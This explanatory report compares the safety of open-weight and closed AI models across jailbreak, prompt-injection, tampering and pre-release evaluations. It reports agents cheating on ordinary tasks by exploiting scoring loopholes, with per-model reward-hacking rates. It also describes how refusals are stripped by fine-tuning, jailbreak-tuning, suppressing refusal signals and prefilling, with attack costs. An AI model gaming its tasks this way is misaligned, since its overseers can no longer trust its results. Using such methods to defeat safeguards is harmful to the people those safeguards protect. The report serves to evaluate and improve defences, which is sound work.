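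Scale AI uses its result to argue that attackers can always turn to a more permissive model, so a frontier model protects nobody by refusing to tell a developer how a port scanner works. This marginal-risk argument is persuasive for port scanners, since explanations of them are easy to find, but it is weaker where the closed model can do something the permissive one cannot. The conclusion also suits Scale AI, which red teams models for frontier labs, whose customers complain when those models refuse.

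### Two public leaderboards

In December 2026, two organisations began publishing regular comparisons of dozens of models. One is Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and sells protection for them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

Two of the benchmarks use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks to seek help with chemical and biological weapons, and report the chance that one attempt succeeds. Jailbreaks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological ones, and against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% and 6.2%. Both models are closed. According to iAfrica, the tracker also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the single-attempt rates understate how often a persistent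 attacker would succeed.

Gray Swan collects many of its attacks from public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which model they are talking to. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and about a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. They achieved 157,308 breaks in total, or 2.8 per hundred messages. The hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3% of messages succeeded, and the easiest was Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, where 11.4% did. If every message were an independent attempt, an attacker would need about 231 messages for an even chance of breaking Terra and six for Nemotron. Real attackers build on their earlier messages, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

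The difference was even larger for hidden instructions, or prompt injection. Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, gave in to at least one of 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nemotron. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These percentages are not comparable with the contest's because each covers 15 attacks. If the attacks are independent, a 94.3% failure rate over 15 attacks corresponds to about 17% per attack.

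Prompt injection usually harms the person or company using the agent, who therefore has every reason to add filters. Someone who wants help with a weapon is a threat to other people, and will choose whichever model gives that help. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that the model is reasonably aligned by default. Nemotron's score gives such a company reason to build defences around the model or choose another one.

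The second leaderboard comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes rankings of AI models. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public tests, including Scale AI's *Fortress*, which has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts on weapons, terrorism and crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, and a panel of language models grades the answers against criteria written for that prompt. The fifth, which Artificial Analysis built, tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

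The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the first. Refusing a harmless request therefore lowers the score. Artificial Analysis restricts the index to harms that almost everybody condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context, so a high score covers only a small part of what an adopter might worry about.

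The testers behind these comparisons have ties to the industry and to each other. Cisco tested open-weight models with a product it sells, and its report recommends professional AI security products. High attack rates help Cisco's sales, although it also reported them for closed models. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers the company's services to frontier labs and builders of open-weight models. Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, and it says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, on the list of risks published with its index, and Cisco, Gray Swan and Scale AI supported that work. Agreement among these organizations is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among independent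 testers would be. SaferAI is a nonprofit and sells no competing model, but Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues publicly that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the service

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety filters, to simulate how a motivated attacker would approach each model. This method suits that purpose, since only attackers on a closed service have to get past its filters. But it means the index compares open-weight models alone with entire closed systems, including their filters, so a difference in scores does not show which model has the better training.

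Let *V* be the share of harmful prompts that produce a violation. The difference that such a test measures has two parts:

*V*(open, alone) − *V*(closed, in service) = [*V*(open, alone) − *V*(closed, alone)] + [*V*(closed, alone) − *V*(closed, in service)].

The published gap between an open-weight model and a closed service combines the difference between the two models with the protection that the service's filters add. Suppose that the open-weight model fails on 40% of prompts and the closed service on 10%, a gap of 30 points. If the closed model alone would fail on 35%, the filters account for 25 of those points. If it would fail on 12%, they account for only two. In the first case, the developer has trained the closed model to resist attacks only slightly better than the open one, so anyone who stole its weights would get a model that is nearly as compliant.

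Artificial Analysis partly separates the effects of the model and the service's filters by distinguishing refusals by the model from those by the service's interface. The share of prompts blocked is only an upper limit on the filters' contribution to the gap. When a filter stops a prompt before it reaches the model, the model's response is unknown, and it might well have refused too. If the service blocks 25% of the harmful prompts, its filters account for at most 25 percentage points of the gap, and possibly none. Services can also return a polite refusal when a filter blocks a prompt, which makes the block hard to distinguish from a refusal by the model.

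Cisco's closed-model study has a related ambiguity. Conley and Chang describe it as a test of the models without a finished product's filters and instructions. But they could reach the models only through an interface the developers control, and an outsider cannot rule out that something on the developer's side intervened.

Prompt tests can also understate the protection a closed service provides, because most of them assume that the attacker can keep trying. UK AISI lists user bans among the measures that require control over access. If a provider closes an account after ten suspicious messages, the chance of success within 200 attempts does not apply to that user, unless the user can easily open another account.

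Tests of open-weight models can have the opposite error and understate what an attacker could achieve. A person with the weights can compute which wordings make a harmful answer more likely and search for them automatically, without changing the weights. Cisco, for instance, tested eight open-weight models as black boxes, so its rates show what an ordinary user could achieve with prompts. A skilled attacker with the same downloaded model might achieve more.

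### Openness and the developer's priorities

Open-weight and closed models also come mostly from different companies. Chang and colleagues attribute the gaps they found to the developers' priorities, an explanation they inferred from what the companies published about their models. Meta tells developers who use Llama that they are in control of safety, and Mistral states that Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms, whereas Google describes rigorous safety protocols for Gemma. The explanation fits some of the results.

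Gemma is a poor example, though. It has about one billion parameters, against 70 billion for the Llama model in the same test. A model that small may be unable to follow a long conversation or produce anything harmful, and a judge can mistake this inability for resistance to the attack. Single-prompt attacks succeeded against Gemma more often than the average for the eight models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded in 73% of conversations with Gemini 3 Pro, Google's much larger closed model.

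In Cisco's tests, attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's open-weight model than its closed one (40% for gpt-oss-20b and 25% for GPT-5.4), but much less often against Google's (26% for Gemma and 73% for Gemini). If openness itself made models easier to attack, both companies' open-weight models should have done worse. The comparisons are inconclusive because neither pair is well matched in size or age and the models faced different prompt sets. Still, they make it unlikely that releasing a model's weights accounts for most of the variation in attack success.

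Gray Swan's reward hacking test involves no attacker. It measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios, for instance by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. Filters for dangerous content would do little to prevent this, so differences between models probably come from training. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst of the 20 tested. But two closed models also did badly, with xAI's Grok 4.7 cheating in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

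CheatBench, a separate benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, shows a similar spread. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Grok cheated 78% of the time, Gemini and DeepSeek 75% each, and Claude Opus 5.5 11%. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, did no worse than Grok and Gemini, which are closed.

Cheating rates vary widely even among closed models from the same developer. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's reputation and the closed weights would therefore give a buyer very little basis for deciding which of the three to trust with an unsupervised task.

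Weaknesses caused by a developer's neglect can also be mistaken for consequences of openness. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every high-risk domain. A published jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged, even through DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek could have trained the new model against this known attack before release, or at least blocked it on its own service. Developers of closed models also differ in how well they protect against attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that of four closed models FAR.AI tested under identical conditions, two withstood the attacks and the other two had their safeguards broken for under $300 each.

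Nationality also complicates the comparison. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are all Chinese, and Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A gap on cyber prompts between Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones may therefore partly reflect what each government asks of developers. Nationality alone does not explain the results, however, since among the American open-weight models in these tests, gpt-oss-20b did comparatively well in Cisco's study and Nemotron did badly in Gray Swan's.

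### A test that would isolate openness

The effect of the service is the easiest part to isolate, using an open-weight model that its developer also offers as a service, as Z.ai and DeepSeek do. Testers would run the same harmful and harmless prompts through a downloaded copy, a downloaded copy with a public filter, and the developer's service. The filter could be Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against written rules. The developer would have to confirm that its service runs the published weights. Everything else should stay the same, including the reasoning mode, the hidden instructions, the number of attempts and the judge. The judge should not know which version produced an answer.

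The difference between the bare copy and the service would then measure what the service adds. The version with a public filter would show how much of that protection a company could recreate on its own machines, which none of the five comparisons measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 10% and 15%, testers would need about 680 prompts in each condition, or somewhat fewer if they analyse the answers prompt by prompt. Scale AI's set is large enough for this, but Cisco's 499 conversations, spread over eight models, are too few.

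Outsiders cannot run a closed model without its filters unless the developer provides that version. OpenAI has given outside testers access to models before it added safeguards, and the same arrangement would supply the missing term in the equation above. If the closed model alone did about as badly as a comparable open-weight one, most of the published gap would come from filters, whereas a much better result would point to training.

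Separating the effect of openness from that of the developer's priorities is harder, because companies do not choose at random which models to publish. Testers could compare open and closed models from the same developer, matched in capability and release date, across several developers, but few companies release such pairs. A developer that offers a model as a service for some weeks before publishing its weights would provide a cleaner test. Testers could attack the service with the best methods available before publication, then attack the same model on the service afterwards with methods that people had since developed on the downloaded weights. Any increase in success beyond the increase over the same period for a similar model that stayed closed would be a reasonable estimate of how much publishing the weights helps people who attack with prompts.

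## Experiments that alter the weights

Unlike prompt tests, tampering evaluations alter the model before testing it. Most safeguards that researchers have tested this way failed, so the more useful results are how much effort it took to break them and which ones lasted longest.

### How testers build a tampering evaluation

Testers start with a model that has a safeguard, then choose a type of alteration and a budget for the hypothetical attacker. They run the same set of prompts on the model before and after altering it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides open-source tools for this comparison. If the safeguard is a trained refusal, the prompts are harmful requests, and a judge grades how fully the model complies. If the developer tried to keep knowledge of a subject out of the model, the prompts are factual questions about that subject, because a model may comply with a request but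 lack the knowledge to fulfill it.

Testers also have to check that the altered model still works. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible, regardless of other damage. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would readily comply with a criminal's requests but give little competent help. *TamperBench* therefore counts an alteration only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than a tenth of its original value. A model that starts at 45% can lose 4.5 points. The test uses only 560 questions, so chance alone can move the score by about two points, nearly half of that allowed loss.

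Fine-tuning on harmful examples is the most studied alteration. Testers can retrain all the weights or, with less computation, train a small added set (a method called LoRA). Jailbreak-tuning is a variant that makes the model more vulnerable to a particular kind of jailbreak. Testers also fine-tune on harmless data, to imitate a customer who adapts a model in good faith. They can also alter a model without training, by editing the weights directly or changing its internal values while it runs. Compressing a model can weaken its safeguards too, but in March 2026 Casper and colleagues reported that nobody had yet systematically tested compression on models built to resist tampering.

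Most evaluations measure a model once before its weights are altered and once after. *TamperTest* measures the model throughout fine-tuning and summarizes the results in one number. This distinguishes a safeguard that fails almost immediately from one that fails near the end, even if both models finish in the same state.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark because they thought the earlier results were not comparable. Each team that proposed a defence had chosen its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and metrics. No two of the four defences they list as examples had undergone the same combination of safety and capability tests. The strength of an attack also depends on its settings, so a team that tries only one configuration may overestimate its defence because the attack was weak.

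TamperBench applied the same nine alterations to each of 21 models: six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one change to the model's internal values. For each model and alteration, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within a limit on lost ability. This made 7,560 trials in total. The models belonged to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most about eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

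All 21 models failed, with the most damaging attack on each producing a score above 0.74. For ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before anyone altered it. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the models, with a mean score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples reached 0.82, so an attacker could do almost as much damage without jailbreak-tuning.

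Post-training made no consistent difference to how well models resisted tampering. Post-trained Qwen3 models resisted slightly better than their base versions, but post-trained Llama models did slightly worse. After tampering, the post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base versions, and apparently scored higher on harmfulness because their harmful answers were better written.

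TAR stood out among the five hardened models. Its designers trained it against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR still scored only 24% under more lenient grading. TAR did better under a different judge of harmfulness, averaging 0.41 after malicious attacks compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, so its benefit depends heavily on the judge.

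Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven defences to three models themselves, producing 21 models in addition to the first 21. Four of the defences ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the three models. Two others reduced the general ability of the Llama models to below 10%, and the models still answered most harmful requests after an attack. The researchers used the settings each defence's inventors recommended, which may not suit every model.

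### Hundreds of steps or thousands

According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that the defences they propose withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The best result that outside testers had confirmed was resistance to only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

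Part of the gap between the defenders' claims and the outside testers' results may come from the change of units. Hossain and colleagues cite the same review but give the defenders' claims in steps, which makes the contrast look starker. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 625 steps, which is roughly what the outside testers found. But units cannot explain the gap if a team did claim resistance to thousands of steps. The second paper also does not independently confirm the first, because Casper is an author of both.

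TAR shows how claims of robustness can change under outside testing. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to prove robust under rigorous red teaming. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* later used several case studies to warn against relying too much on current defences of this kind. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of the comparison of defences in *Deep Ignorance* because they considered it expensive and delicate. They noted that two earlier studies had found it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

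Defenders can honestly report good results if they assume a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited an attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. Booster, a defence they tuned against this attack, lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences they tuned brought the score below 0.82 on any model. Such defences may be more useful in fine-tuning services for closed models, because the provider can limit the number of steps, whereas nobody can limit a person who has downloaded the model.

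Even an accurate count of the fine-tuning steps a defence withstands is a poor measure of protection, because steps are cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attack in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, took longer, at about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips for roughly 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at around $200. At that rate, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes and cost $10, so a defence that withstood 10,000 steps instead of 500 would add only $190 to the attacker's bill. As O'Brien and colleagues observe, anyone who can run the first hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run the rest.

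Data may be a more serious obstacle. The attack used 24,453 documents from a research collection on biology that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The collection's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, a thousand times the estimated cost of the computing. But an attacker might manage with fewer or worse documents. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort spent on such data and the success of the attack is poorly understood.

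### Alterations without training

A count of training steps also misses alterations that require no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. The first attack suppressed the internal signal that accompanies a refusal, and the second, which was much weaker, supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The table gives the first attack's results on one set of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, along with each version's score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge.

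| Version of the model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | General knowledge before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 68% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47% |

These rates are for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 altered versions of each model and counted a prompt as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. With a single version, picked in advance using other prompts, the rate was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. TAR's advantage is uncertain, though, because in another experiment the same kind of alteration succeeded on 83% of prompts against a TAR version of the same model. Either way, TAR's loss of general knowledge is large, at about 20 points.

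Developers can also train a model to resist this alteration. When Kuo and colleagues did so with a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, the success rate fell from 93% to 49%, but the model went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, since people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal values using far fewer resources.

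### Filtering the training data

The safeguards discussed so far mostly suppress something the model has already learned. A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without such a filter. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of vocabulary linked to biological threats, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The stricter version removed all of them. A gentler version used a small classifier in the final phase to decide which flagged documents were harmless enough to keep. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

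To measure the effect, the researchers used a multiple-choice biology test as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. This left 868 questions. They also added a version in which the model could not compare the choices.

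The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biological text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. The contrast was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia, which contains little about biological threats. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject. Changing the models' internal values was surprisingly effective against filtering. This attack raised scores on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the other version, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model had become better at guessing.

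Filtering is much less effective when the user supplies the missing information. In one experiment, researchers gave each model a question and a biology abstract that answered it, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such material itself.

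O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a fact on a single web page, but less so when the hard part is finding and combining scattered sources. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own subject better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also search it badly. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

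The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. The provider could train the model without hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts. With open weights, anyone can connect the model to any database they can obtain.

Filtering also works better for some kinds of harm than others. It seems to suit precise technical knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents. Models trained on data without toxic text have not been consistently safer, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering could remove offensive hacking skills but leave defensive ones. They also report that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters to explain the different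 outcomes. A failed filter can also waste a long training run, since the developer may not discover the failure until the end.

### Accidental loss of safeguards

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents does much the same thing as an attacker, only with different data, and can weaken the model's safeguards as a result. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Across the models they tested, harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness but barely reduced ability, so a company that checks only whether the adapted model does its job would probably not notice. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists this among the accident risks of open weights and warns that even commonly used datasets can cause it.

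When a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, the developer's red-team results no longer describe the model the company runs. To find out how its training changed the model, the company needs to test it with the same harmful and harmless prompts before and after, and repeat this whenever it trains the model again. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service have the same problem.

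Companies have better remedies for accidental damage than for attacks. They can put a filter in front of the adapted model, and their customers cannot switch it off because they do not have the weights. Some training methods that fail against attackers may also reduce accidental damage. A defence called CRL made no difference to malicious fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

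### The largest models

Most of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, while the largest open-weight models have around a trillion. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of attacks on two models between those sizes. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter versions under the same kind of attack. The larger models were no more resistant in this range, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

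If the cost of each tampering step rises in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of steps stays the same, the $200 attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $29,000 on a model with one trillion. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would lower the figure, while spreading the work over many chips would raise it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that at the frontier this risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors, but a cost of $29,000 would not stop a professional criminal group.

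The number of steps an attacker needs is harder to predict. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports no known rigorous study of how this number changes with model size. An attacker might need fewer steps on a larger model if larger models learn more from each example.

Experiments on small models also cannot measure how much harm follows once the safeguards are gone. The judge in TamperBench gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and a weak model can write one that would fail in practice. A frontier model with the same score could be far more dangerous, because its instructions are more likely to work.

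The evidence for filtering has a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they scored 50% on the original biology test, four points more than someone would get by always choosing the longest answer. They did not train the models to follow instructions as a chatbot does. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless documents, or need a stricter filter to keep that knowledge out. The cleanest test would be to train a frontier model twice, once with the filter and once without, but few organisations other than the developers could afford it.

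## What developers test before they release weights

Developers have the resources to run tampering tests on large models, and they can do so before releasing the weights. OpenAI published the fullest account of such a test in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Earlier open-weight releases usually reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

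### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the test to inform a decision under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and how much more an attacker could get out of it. They left out self-improvement because they considered the model far from High there and doubted that a little more training would change this.

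The researchers assumed an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by training a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good answers. They used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so the simulated attacker had better tools than most real ones would.

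OpenAI first removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe prompts. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks, so OpenAI knew before the release that refusal training would not stop a capable attacker. The model also had no tamper-resistant safeguards, according to a comparison of developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), so the case for releasing it had to rest on what it was unable to do.

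For biology, the researchers then trained the model to answer specialist questions with the help of a web browser. In early experiments, it had lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, plant errors in existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could again browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that held solutions.

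OpenAI compared the result with o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that complied with every request, which gave an upper estimate of what someone could obtain from o3 through jailbreaks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI.

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
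|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how in biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
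| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Virology, molecular biology and related knowledge | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Hacking exercises of professional difficulty | Lower | Not compared |
| Cyber ranges | Attacks in several steps on an emulated network | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Malicious fine-tuning substantially improved the model's biology results, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored about zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

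In cybersecurity, the same effort raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused a cyber task in these tests, so removing refusals did not help, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from weaknesses that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Other methods, including training on successful solutions, raised the score by no more than four points.

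An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on another organisation's live network would probably attract attention.

The study also helps to explain why OpenAI's data filtering did so little for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A model can still learn a fact from half the documents that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document in their stricter version, and their filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better.

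### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI's reasoning depended on two comparisons. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 overall, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so an attacker's version of gpt-oss should be below High as well. The altered model also scored only slightly above the open-weight models already available, so releasing gpt-oss seemed to add little risk. Wallace and colleagues say these findings were one factor in the decision to release the model.

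The evidence was stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. All the models failed the cyber ranges without hints, and four of the five ranges were easy. A model that cannot complete an easy exercise is very unlikely to manage a real attack unaided, although a high score would not prove that a model can attack a real company. In biology, the altered model was already close to or level with o3 on several tests, and most of those tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. Some scores also had margins of error several points wide, so the tests could have missed a small advantage for either model.

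The comparison with o3 left little room for error in biology. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology only the month before. If o3 was just below the threshold, a slightly better attack on gpt-oss might have crossed it. The researchers say their attack may have been too weak because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not continue the model's original training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They took the o4-mini comparison as a sign that adding such documents would bring no quick gains, but they did not test this directly.

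The problem with the comparison with open-weight models is that OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss. To measure marginal risk, testers need to know the worst that the same attacker could do with each model. Both scores are only lower bounds on that worst case, so the real gap could be smaller than the measured one if the same fine-tuning would have raised DeepSeek R1's score, or larger if a better attack would have raised gpt-oss's. Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, which is plausible because it alone had the extra training, but they could not say by how much.

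The scores also date from August 2025, and the weights are still in circulation. An attacker can now give gpt-oss better tools or train it on examples from stronger models, though few would, because better open-weight models are available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach the scores of earlier closed ones, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. By then gpt-oss was 16 months old. Very little can be inferred from its scores about the danger of current models, and the case is now useful mainly for its method.

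That method supports a release only while the altered model is too weak to do serious harm. Wallace and colleagues expected this to change, and warned that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. Developers would then need safeguards that survive tampering, or society would need to be better prepared for the attacks.

### METR's review of the method

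Before the release, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to look for weaknesses in the method. One of them was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the attack or added tests, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR began with a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, the model used for the draft's preliminary results. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

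METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Two of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA, the test on protocol errors. According to METR, o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test might decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. METR also asked for training data more like the test, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. Without that change, a low score might have shown only that nobody had trained the model for the task.

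Other urgent recommendations were for OpenAI to describe its hypothetical attacker more precisely, show how scores changed with more computing during the test, and separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of the full 17 as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

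The remaining urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compares with o3 but cannot check whether o3 belongs below High. METR notes that o3 also scored below experts on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added for this study. This means o3 fell short of experts on two of five tests. It would not count as High if a model must beat experts on every test, but if beating them on most tests is enough, o3 already qualified, and a finding that gpt-oss was slightly weaker would be much less reassuring.

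METR proposes that developers publish fixed thresholds before testing, or at least show them to outside reviewers in advance. Otherwise, a company could move the threshold after seeing the scores, and nobody outside would know.

OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also excluded the possibility of starting from a version of gpt-oss that someone else had retrained. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, giving an attacker a model with far more specialist training than the attacker could afford. METR lists this scenario among the things that OpenAI did not ask it to consider.

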